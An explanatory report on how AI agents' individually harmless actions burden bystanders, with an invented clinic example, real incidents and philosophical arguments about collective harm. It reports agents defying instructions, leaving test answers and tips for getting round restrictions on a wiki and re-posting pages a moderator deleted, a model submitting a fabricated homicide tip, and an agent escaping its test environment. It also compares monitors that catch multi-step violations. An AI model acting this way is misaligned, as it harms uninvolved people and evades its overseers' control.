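# Bystander exposure when AI agents take individually harmless actions

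## What is bystander exposure, and how can a harmless action cause it?

Bystander exposure occurs when an AI agent's actions can affect people who never asked for its help. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools or a body, over several steps and with limited supervision. It may book appointments, query a shop's website every few minutes or push a trolley through a workshop. Other people use the same calendar, website and floor, so an agent can follow its instructions and break no rule, yet still block their path or make them wait longer.

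Concern for bystanders predates language models. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, treated the bystander as a distinct role and described a method for evaluating robots from that position. Software agents can affect a wider group than the people standing near a robot, because their actions can reach anyone who depends on the same server.

### The parties and what they share

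Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper. They count a system as more agentic if it has harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, adapts better to surprises and needs less supervision. Such a system plans, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and begins again, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. An agent running this loop may act on someone else's calendar dozens of times before any person checks, whereas a chatbot that answers one question doesn't act on it at all.

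The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can stop it. A principal is anyone whose instructions the agent should follow. One person often fills both roles, as when someone runs a booking assistant at home for their own appointments. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses these terms a little differently. It lists Anthropic, operators and users as principals, and reserves "operator" for businesses and individuals who access the model through its programming interface.

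A bystander is anyone affected by an agent's action who is neither its principal nor its operator and who did not agree to be affected. Anthropic asks its model to keep caring about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, such as the other side in a negotiation. That person takes part in the conversation, but most bystanders do not. For example, a patient who cannot find an appointment sends no message to the booking agent, and the agent's input may not mention the patient at all.

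A harmless action can expose bystanders through a shared resource, meaning anything that both they and the agent depend on, such as a server, a road, a queue, a form inbox or a workspace. The resource's owner can be a bystander too. A clinic that puts its calendar online has agreed to take bookings, but it is much less clear that it has agreed to whatever many programs may do with the calendar before they book.

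A side effect is a change an agent makes that its task did not require. In *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish damage to the surroundings, which clumsy agents tend to cause, from the exhaustion of resources everybody needs, which very capable agents may cause. They attribute both to the way people specify what a system should achieve but leave out most of what it should not do, assuming that is common sense.

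A bystander's loss is a side effect when the agent's task did not require the action that caused it. If an agent's task is to book an appointment and it takes the last free one, the next patient has lost an ordinary competition. If the agent also blocks two slots that it never uses, the loss of those slots is a side effect. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents working on shared resources went beyond their own tasks to do one another favours that nobody had requested, and some of these caused harm downstream. An instruction to edit only what their own task needed ended the favours, and the agents that owned the resources still completed all their tasks.

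### Exposure comes before harm

Exposure means being within reach of an action's effects, whether or not harm follows. Machine safety has long distinguished exposure from harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), an international standard for designers, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. The harm may occur immediately or over time. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A worker who walks past an unguarded saw every workday for a year is in a hazardous situation about two hundred times, even if the saw never injures them.

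The idea applies to software with little adjustment. *Hazardous situation* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers exposure of property, livestock and the environment as well as people. Its companion entry, *hazard zone* (2013), covers the space around a "product, process or service", while the machinery standard covers only the space around machines.

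Distinguishing exposure from harm is useful because an operator can reduce exposure without knowing how often it leads to harm. If people come within reach of an action n times, and each occasion leads to harm with probability p, the expected number of harms is n × p. When p is one in a thousand, an operator who waits for complaints will see about a thousand exposures for each complaint. The operator can instead count n from the first day and work to reduce it. But n is a crude measure because it ignores severity. A hundred people beside a slow trolley may matter less than one person beside a press.

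Public records of AI failures have begun to make a similar distinction. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. Its list of harms covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. However, the monitor finds its cases in news articles, and a calendar three-quarters full of provisional holds would not make the news. The only likely record of an exposure that small is the service's or the agent's log.

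An agent's actions can reduce a bystander's options, which is more than exposure but less than visible harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. The colleagues have fewer options even if none of them has missed a meeting. The paper measures a person's ability to affect outcomes as the mutual information between their actions and the later state of the world. This is high when different actions lead to different outcomes and zero when every action leads to the same one. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total on this measure over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

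Yang and colleagues trained assistants in grid worlds to increase only one user's influence, and the bystander lost influence in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These are toy worlds of walls and boxes, and the simulated bystander never learns to respond, so we can infer little about offices from the percentages. The results do show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without ill will if its objective leaves the bystander out.

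### An invented example: the full calendar

Suppose a hypothetical clinic offers 40 appointment slots online. Patients may book for themselves or have an AI agent do it. Each agent holds three slots for ten minutes, compares them with the patient's diary, books one and releases the other two. A careful human assistant might do the same by telephone, and the clinic's rules allow it.

Thirteen agents working at the same time hold 39 appointment slots between them, and a fourteenth takes the last one. A patient who opens the page now sees a full calendar, although nobody has booked anything, and may well give up or go to an emergency department instead.

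The calendar can fill without a rush. If 84 agents arrive at even intervals over an hour and each keeps its holds for ten minutes, 14 agents are holding slots at any moment. Real arrivals bunch together, particularly if the clinic releases its slots at eight o'clock and every agent checks then, so the calendar would sometimes fill at a much lower hourly rate. Shortening the holds reduces the number of occupied slots proportionally. With two-minute holds, the same 84 arrivals would occupy only eight or nine slots on average.

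Exposure begins well before the calendar is full. When five agents hold 15 slots, 25 remain visible. A patient with a free week can book one of those and never notice the holds, but if the agents pick at random, a patient who can come only at 8.30 on Tuesday has a 15 in 40 chance, or 37.5%, of finding that slot on hold. The clinic could watch the share of slots on hold, which passes one half when the seventh agent arrives, and step in while most patients can still book.

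### Four routes from a harmless act to a burden

The clinic's trouble comes from volume. An action that barely affects others when done once can do them considerable harm when one agent repeats it or many agents do it at the same time. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests, none of which is improper on its own. Many agents can cause this kind of harm without coordinating, because similar models tend to react alike to the same cue. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip and added one sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty.

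Crowding does not affect everyone equally. In Ezaki and colleagues' mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Those people could switch to an empty road, but the clinic's patients have only one calendar.

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to an outside address. Each step is routine office work, but together they leak confidential data. The bystanders are the people whose details were in the file. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use this case in *SafetyDrift* to define a pattern in which every action appears safe in its immediate context, but the whole trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, violates a safety rule. The steps can also be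 taken by different agents. If one robot parks a trolley on the left of a fire door and another leaves a crate on the right, they block the door together even though neither would have blocked it alone.

A single harmless action can be enough to expose bystanders if its setting has changed. A dummy message that would disappear in a practice form takes up a clerk's morning when it is sent to a public inbox. The change of setting can be hard to see when agents work across organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that a data field called "deadline" or "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver, so both agents act correctly by their own reading and nothing flags the error.

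An agent can also expose bystanders by failing to clear away holds, files or objects. If a booking agent crashes while comparing three slots it has on hold, the slots become available again only because the clinic's system ends every hold after ten minutes. Without that limit, they would stay blocked until a member of staff noticed. Agents can also be left behind. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that starts helpers and is then shut down, while the helpers keep running with nobody in charge of them.

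### Why a check on each action misses all four

Many safeguards check whether an action is acceptable just before it happens. In the clinic, such a safeguard would approve each of the fourteen agents' requests for three of the 40 slots, because each request is within the rules. Each approval would be right, considered alone. But the requests don't include the number that matters, which is how many slots are already on hold. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) models scarce resources with a similar lack of information. Each agent decides whether to use the resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are.

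Inspecting a single action can miss different information depending on how the exposure arises. When several actions combine to cause it, the inspection misses the earlier steps. When the cause is a change of setting, it misses what the action means to the people affected. Leftovers pose a different problem because the burden comes from something the agent failed to do, so there is no action to inspect.

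Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how well monitors detect violations that arise from combinations of actions. They ran an agent through 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment and tested several monitors on 72 of the resulting traces. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces. Adding the three most recent actions to its input raised detection to only 57.9% and increased false alarms. A monitor that kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had seen and the most powerful tool it had used caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. The comparison somewhat favors this monitor, because most of the labels that defined a violation came from similar rules about tools and files. Still, the large gap is consistent with the explanation that the single-step judge did worse because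 it had no memory of the sequence.

Keeping a longer record of one agent's actions does not help when the harm comes from the number of agents. Each of the clinic's fourteen agents leaves a record that looks harmless, and each record may be held by a different operator. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which the harm arises from many reasonable steps and no single step is decisive. They add that tests of single agents cannot reveal it and that no participant can observe the whole population from its own position. In the clinic's case, the calendar system has access to the total number of blocked slots, so it could refuse any new hold once 20 are blocked. It would still check requests one at a time, but against the state of the shared resource.

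### Misuse and break-ins are a different problem

Chocron and colleagues classify harmful agent behaviour by the operator's intent. Harm is unintentional when the operator does not seek it, regardless of its severity or who is responsible, and intentional when it is the purpose of the deployment. A tout who sends fourteen agents to block the calendar and then sells the slots causes intentional harm. The clinic's log might look the same in both cases, so a limit on holds would also help against the tout, but the remedies for bad intent mostly come from fraud and security work.

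Break-ins also fall outside the subject, even where the operator meant no harm. Chocron and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forcing a way past an access control is objectionable the first time, unlike a harmless act that goes wrong through repetition or setting, and a check on that one action could in principle stop it. An agent that copies out private data because an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page is also outside the subject, because the attacker intended the harm, though the operator may be innocent.

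## What has happened when agents and robots shared services and spaces with other people?

Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented clinic because some of the machines were not AI agents, and in two cases the agents also took clearly harmful actions. But people outside the operating companies recorded some of the effects, so we can trace how a small action affected someone who had no part in it.

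### A homicide tip in Philadelphia

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer described the case, without naming the police force, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

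Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to the list quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The list did not cover submitting forms. That omission is understandable, since many web forms are search boxes or newsletter sign-ups, where invented text rarely bothers anyone. The ban on submitting "anything destructive" may not stop a false tip, because a model that judges the text alone will find nothing destructive in three polite sentences offering help, which become harmful only when a detective reads them as a witness's statement.

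Only one tip of this kind is known. According to the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a Claude model also submitted forms to an undisclosed government website instead of stopping before submitting them. This related event suggests that a stricter instruction would not have fully solved the problem.

The tip did little harm in Philadelphia. It went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, so the police spent time only on finding it afterwards and answering for it in public. Exposure was much wider, because the tip could have affected investigators who might have followed it up, a family waiting for news, and anyone a detective could have connected with that street. The police did not explain why it went to spam, but the sorting of tips at the receiving end stopped it, and nothing on the operator's side did. The same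 action by the model could have had a different result if the message had been more plausible or the site had forwarded every tip.

The police could hardly have discovered the invented tip themselves, because it looked like any other message from a stranger. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, in a review of stored traces. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company had to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. Both judgements can be right, since Anthropic was describing the damage and the police were also objecting to how long they had been exposed without knowing it.

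This case is an example of the change of setting, one of the four routes from a harmless act to a burden. Testers enter made-up text on practice pages, where even an invented witness statement affects nobody. The model did the same on a page where real people read the answers.

### The moderator of a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Anyone may edit it, so a single edit is welcome, and a moderator can undo even a useless one with a single click.

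In May 2026, as Techzine reported, AI agents began to create and edit large numbers of pages on the wiki to leave messages for one another. Totals vary with the counting method. ICT Business gives about 18,000 posts, of which researchers identified nearly 17,000 as specific agent edits, while other accounts give more than 15,000. Even the lowest figure is 750 times the site's traffic for the preceding ten years.

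The wiki's moderator had to deal with this. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator first noticed spam posts on 2 June. By 16 June there were thousands of edits within a week. For six weeks the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening deleting pages one by one, which took tens of hours in total. Even twenty hours would average about half an hour an evening, on a site that had needed almost no attention for years. Over five days in June, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day.

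Most of this burden came from the number of pages. A program can create a page in moments, but the moderator had to delete each one by hand. The rest came from pages the agents no longer needed. Unlike the clinic's holds, wiki pages do not expire, so every message an agent had finished with stayed up until a person deleted it. If the operator had made its agents delete their own pages, the moderator would have had much less work, though the site's public list of changes would still have filled up.

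The case only partly fits the idea of individually harmless actions. According to the AFP report carried as Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), the agents were defying their instructions, and their posts contained answers to test questions and tips for getting round restrictions. That was serious for the company testing them, but the content made little difference to the moderator, since 18,000 harmless posts would have taken just as long to delete. The agents' response to the clean-up mattered more. When pages began to disappear, agents set up backup pages and pointed one another to them. An edit to an open wiki may be harmless while nobody has objected, but once a moderator is deleting such pages every evening, an agent that posts a replacement is overriding an objection it has evidently noticed.

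The moderator had noticed the problem in June but took it for spam. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the wiki in late August while investigating unauthorised behaviour by agents. The public learned what had happened in early September, when Reuters reported their findings. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The researchers found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had noticed it and shut the agents down. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. It called the episode misalignment, meaning that a system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing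 such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company.

After the story came out, other people looked for similar cases and found smaller ones. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a high school teacher's chemistry wiki had received close to 30 edits between May and July. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested the address of a single campus news item tens of thousands of times. Those requests recorded the agents' queries, along with one user's access key for a crime-data service, in a log that anyone could read. That user, who had no connection to the university, was also a bystander.

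The agents' actions on the teacher's wiki were the same as on DseWiki, but thirty edits over three months are a nuisance that a teacher might clear in one sitting or never notice. Reuters, as quoted in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026), said the behaviour was not hacking and was in some respects "closer to spam". The comparison fits because one spam message is also trivial, and the damage depends on how many arrive. The wider search calls for some caution, because most of the further finds consisted of a handful of posts and much of the activity had no independent confirmation, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Volunteers could read what the agents had written, but for most of the new sites they could not tell who had been running the agents.

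### Crawlers and the sites that pay for them

Websites had carried a similar load from crawlers for some time before agents arrived. A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, often to collect training data for AI models. Crawlers are simpler than agents because they mostly repeat one operation and do not choose between tools or change their plans in pursuit of a goal. They burden a site mainly through the number of requests they make, so the burden is easier to measure than that of an agent that posts, edits and fills in forms.

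Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed web pages that May, almost 10 of them in a single day. The bandwidth cost the site more than $5,000. A bug made the crawler download the same files over and over. The crawler had no bandwidth limit, and it did not use the standard signals that servers provide to show that a file has not changed since the last visit.

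At that price, a gigabyte cost Read the Docs about seven cents, so a ten-megabyte download would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. No reasonable host would object to that. But more than seven million such downloads add up to 73 terabytes, even though no single one does the damage. When Read the Docs blocked the crawlers that its network provider had identified as collecting data for AI, traffic for downloaded files fell by about three-quarters, from roughly 800 gigabytes a day to 200. Read the Docs estimated that this saved about $1,500 a month.

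The Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to automated programs and said that their visits can cost more to serve than people's. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, and serving those copies is cheap. Requests for rarely read pages have to travel to the core data centre, which costs more. People tend to look at the same pages at the same time, while crawlers go through all pages, including ones that nobody has opened for months. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

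A crawler that reads one obscure page does what a human reader does and puts the same load on the site. Crawlers differ from human readers only in their pattern of requests across millions of pages. A simple count of requests therefore understates the burden, because two visitors who make the same number of requests can create very different loads.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believed were operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its servers, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). Researchers, librarians and developers use this service to search Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia, and a single query is ordinary use. During a partial outage in May 2026, half of the external queries timed out, and six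 servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

A librarian whose query failed that day was clearly a bystander, but it is less certain that the agents were responsible. The Foundation said only that their traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, and a service near its limit can fail because of everyone's queries combined. If a server can answer 1,000 queries a minute and receives 1,100, it makes little sense to ask which hundred were the surplus, but one can ask who could have sent fewer without much loss. An operator with a large fleet can usually spread its queries over a longer period, which a person with only one query cannot do.

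Not everything the Foundation found was harmless. It also reported failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, which should be classed with break-ins, and unapproved edits, almost all of them tests on pages that general readers do not see. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, explained that Wikimedia allows automated editing if the bot's owner discloses it and community editors approve it. Disclosure links an account to a person, so the site's staff can ask that person to slow down without first having to work out where the traffic comes from.

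Records date the outage to 13 May, and the Foundation published its findings on 5 October, after its own investigation into whether agents had affected its sites as they had others. The quotation in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) shows that the investigation concentrated on agents operated by OpenAI, so it could not establish how much of the load came from other companies. People who could not use the service in May waited nearly five months for even a possible explanation.

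### Two valid operations and a missing record

In the cases so far, the burden came mainly from volume or from a change of setting. The clearest large example of harm from a combination of actions is the outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025, though no AI agent was involved. Amazon's summary of the event sets out the order of the steps.

Many companies store data in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. To reach it, a program must first look up its network address in the domain name system, the internet's address book. DynamoDB runs on many machines, so automated software keeps its entries up to date. One component, the planner, regularly draws up a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three others, called enactors, put the latest plan into effect. They work independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

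Shortly before the outage, one enactor became unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time, but the planner kept producing newer plans while the enactor worked through the list of addresses. A second enactor quickly applied one of these newer plans everywhere, then began a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At about the same time, the slow enactor reached the region's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, as designed. Because that plan was now in use, deleting it removed all the addresses for the database in that region.

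Both operations followed their own rules. Applying a plan that has passed its check is normal, and so is deleting one that is long out of date. The clean-up alone would have removed a file that nobody needed, and the slow enactor alone would have left the service running for a while on an old but workable list of machines. The harm depended on both operations and their order. It is fair to say that the slow enactor's flaw was relying on a check that had gone out of date, but a monitor that checked whether each step was permitted at the moment the software decided on it would still have approved both.

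These processes had run a great many times before a single unlucky coincidence caused this result. The error also left the software unable to correct itself, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. Programs could not find the database from 11.48 p.m. Pacific time until between 2.25 and 2.40 a.m. Amazon discovered the trouble almost at once because its customers' systems were failing, and its engineers identified the address records as the source within 50 minutes. By contrast, the tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days, since it was a false message in an inbox and did not stop a service.

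Unlike Amazon's direct customers, most of the people who used those customers' services had no contract with Amazon. People trying to send a message on Signal or check their account at a British bank found the service interrupted, and probably few of them knew that it relied on a database in Virginia.

The volume of work then caused a second problem. Amazon's system for managing virtual servers keeps a kind of lease on each physical machine and renews it regularly, and the renewals depend on the database. Many leases lapsed during the outage, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet. Each renewal was harmless by itself, but thousands at once timed out before they could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue, which kept the system from recovering. Amazon's summary calls this state congestive collapse. Engineers ended it by restricting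 the incoming work and restarting some of the machines that handled it, and the leases were back in place at 5:28 a.m. Other delays lasted into the afternoon.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put traffic lights out over a large part of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, much as human drivers are supposed to do. In some cases, however, a car would first request confirmation of its choice from a human employee.

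A single request for confirmation is a precaution, and the car waits only briefly for an answer before driving on. Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but that the power cut had caused a spike in these requests. They came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening.

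This can happen suddenly. As an invented example, suppose that 20 employees each need half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 38 requests arrive each minute at an even pace, hardly anyone waits. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes there are 100 unanswered requests, and a car that asks now will wait two and a half minutes. Whatever the actual numbers, an extra request adds almost no delay until requests exceed capacity. After that, each one lengthens the wait for all the cars behind it, and for the drivers, cyclists and bus passengers behind those cars.

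Residents could see the stopped cars for themselves and posted videos of them the same night, but they could not tell why the cars had stopped. From the pavement, a car waiting for an employee to respond looks the same as one that has broken down, and only Waymo could explain that a shared queue connected cars in different parts of the city. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its present scale. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

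The route here was again volume, triggered by a change of setting. The example shows that caution is not always the safe choice. Safety researchers generally recommend that a machine stop and ask a human when in doubt, but this advice assumes that a human is free to answer and that stopping is harmless. A car stopped in a street takes up space that other people need. Cars with the same software also tend to hesitate at the same kind of junction. A thousand human drivers would have hesitated for different lengths of time, and none would have had to wait for the same office to respond.

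Emergency crews had raised this objection well before the power cut. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The count includes cars from Cruise, which has since ended its robotaxi service, and it mixes different kinds of event. Driving into a cordoned-off area is a mistake from the start, whereas stopping in front of a fire station is more typical of this report's subject, because the same stop a hundred metres further on would inconvenience almost nobody. The figure is too old to describe today's cars, which run newer software and are much more numerous.

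Delivery robots can also endanger a bystander by doing something harmless to most people. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road as the lights were about to change. A delivery robot waiting to cross was blocking the sloping section of kerb she needed to get off the road. Most people could have stepped round it, but Ackerman was stuck in the roadway until she forced her way up past it. The university paused the trial after she described the incident publicly. One robot stopping once was enough to put her in danger, so the risk did not depend on a large number of robots or repeated stops.

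An average across all pedestrians would not have revealed her experience. If 500 people pass a waiting robot and 499 of them lose a second each, the average delay is tiny whatever happens to the last one. Such burdens fall on people with few alternatives, like the clinic's patient who could come at only one time, and those people may be too rare to show up in an operator's totals.

### Why the cases give no rate

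These cases cannot show how often an agent's harmless-looking action ends up burdening someone. That rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of all comparable actions, and nobody has published the second number. The one false tip in Philadelphia would be a rate of one in a thousand if the exercise that produced it involved a thousand submitted forms, but one in a million if it involved a million. Waymo came closest to giving a total when it counted more than 7,000 dark signals crossed, but it did not also report how many cars had waited too long for an answer.

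The number of harmful events is also uncertain, because it depends on who is looking. On 9 September 2026, Nolan reported at least 12 other websites with traces of the agents that had used DseWiki. A day later, Cornelißen put the figure at more than 20. The figure rose because more people were searching and they knew by then which names and phrases to search for, not because the agents had reached another eight sites overnight.

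They also searched where traces are easy to find. A wiki's edit history is public, so outsiders could reconstruct months later what had happened there. The inbox behind a web form is private, and a visitor who gives up on a slow website leaves hardly any record. The known cases therefore over-represent burdens that are visible from outside or that an operator chose to disclose.

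## Who is answerable for a harm that no single action causes?

Suppose a public database fails under the combined queries of fifty operators' agents, as Wikimedia's query service may have in May 2026. Each operator can truthfully say that the database would have failed even without its agents' queries. If that defense excuses one operator, it excuses all fifty, and the people who needed the database can hold nobody accountable. Philosophers have debated this kind of defense for decades, and judges have heard versions of it in lawsuits about crawlers, mass emails and, since 2025, AI agents.

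### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the first version of the case, as retold in the New Statesman, every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times, once every ten seconds, and in less than three hours the pain is agonising. Nobody doubts that these torturers do wrong, even though the victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes.

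Parfit then changed the method. Each torturer now presses a single button, which turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. When everyone has pressed, each victim has received a thousand turns and is in the same agony as before. But no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse, so each can claim to have harmed no one.

Parfit thought this claim plainly mistaken and offered two explanations. An effect may be a harm even if nobody can perceive it. Or an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, whatever it does alone. Parfit's fuller statement of this second principle requires that the people acting know that enough others are doing the same. The torturers know this, but the booking agents in the clinic example may know nothing about one another, and their operators may not either. So under this principle, the torturers are more clearly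 in the wrong than the operators, unless the operators ought to have found out.

### One chance in 25 of ordering 25 chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defended a reply that looks only at what a single act can be expected to do. Imagine a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. One purchase in 25 triggers an order, and that order is for 25 birds. A buyer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold since the last crate has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised:

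1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

Each purchase has the same expected effect as if the butcher ordered one bird for each customer. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes orders less frequent and larger in the same proportion. *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, applies this reasoning to factory-farmed chicken and to a seat on a transatlantic flight.

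The torturers' case looks harder to explain this way, since no turn of the switch seems to trigger anything. Kagan answered that some turns must. If the victim reports mild pain at the start and agony at the end, the report has to change somewhere in between. Suppose it changes at 20 of the thousand turns, each time by a twentieth of the way to agony. A turn chosen at random then has a 2% chance of making things worse by a twentieth, so its expected effect is one thousandth of the full agony. Each button affects a thousand victims, so each torturer can expect to cause as much suffering as one victim's full agony, which is what each caused under the old method.

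If the argument works, it also applies to servers and calendars. The fifty operators would then lose their excuse, because each has some chance of sending the query that overloads the database and causes large harm. Two objections limit the argument.

### Harms without an edge, and lines that nobody reaches

The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that some harms have no sharp threshold. If torturers question a victim twice at the same setting, the victim might say "bad" the first time and "quite bad" the second, so a changed report need not mean changed pain. Pain may worsen gradually, with no exact point where it becomes worse than it was one turn earlier. In that case, each turn has zero chance of triggering a change, so its expected harm is also zero, however large the harm that a change would bring.

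How much this matters for agents depends on the resource. The clinic's calendar has a clear threshold, the last free slot. A slow website is more like the torture case. If each query delays everyone else's page by a hundredth of a millisecond, no visitor can feel the effect of one query, though a hundred thousand of them add a full second. A log of that delay can show that a query changed something, but not whether it left anyone worse off.

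Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gave a different objection to this reply. Even where there is a threshold, a single act may be far less likely to reach it than the average suggests, because suppliers keep buffers. Suppose the butcher now stocks 200 chickens a week, sells between 140 and 160, throws the rest away, and would order another crate only if sales passed 180. A customer who raises the week's sales from 151 to 152 changes nothing. The chance that one purchase carries sales past 180 might be one in a million, which would make the expected effect 25 millionths of a chicken.

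Defenders of the expected-effect argument can fairly reply that buffers cost money. A butcher who throws away 40 chickens a week has a reason to order fewer, and one whose sales are rising has a reason to order more, so over a year orders tend to follow demand. A buyer who doesn't know which purchase would change the order may still do best to assume that theirs has something near the average effect. But this reply depends on how particular businesses behave, and it will hold better for some than for others.

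Websites have buffers because their owners pay for more capacity than they need on an ordinary day. An extra query at four in the morning therefore has almost no chance of harming anyone, but the same query at a busy moment may have a considerable chance. The average over a whole day is a poor estimate of the risk at either time.

### What changes when the buyers are copies of one program

A shopper cannot see the butcher's order book and has to rely on averages, but an agent can sometimes see the actual numbers. The clinic's calendar shows how many slots remain. If 30 are free, holding three leaves plenty for the next patient, but if only three are free, the same hold leaves none. The probability in Kagan's calculation is then close to zero or close to one. Ignorance is a weaker excuse here because the agent could have checked how many slots were free.

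An agent cannot always check how busy a service is, because many services do not publish this. A reading can also go out of date before the agent acts on it, as the slow program's check did in the Amazon outage. If ten agents see nine free slots in the same second, each may find room for its three holds, although together they need 30.

Unlike shoppers, copies of one model tend to choose alike, as Ezaki and colleagues' routing agents did. Suppose that an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which checks a bus timetable once a minute, and that the timetable's server becomes very slow above 600 checks a minute. If one copy switched to checking every five minutes, the load would fall from 1,000 to 999.2 checks a minute and no passenger would benefit. But the copies share a model and a set of instructions, so whatever leads one to check less often will probably lead the others to do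 the same. If they all switched, the load would fall to 200. It therefore makes more sense to judge the policy (the rule that all the copies follow) than one copy's choice.

Most of the philosophical difficulty disappears within a single fleet. A change of policy is big enough to use up a buffer, and people can feel its effects, so neither objection to Kagan has much force there. An operator who asks "what if everyone did that?" about a fleet is forecasting what its agents will do, whereas shoppers who ask the same question are imagining something that will probably never happen.

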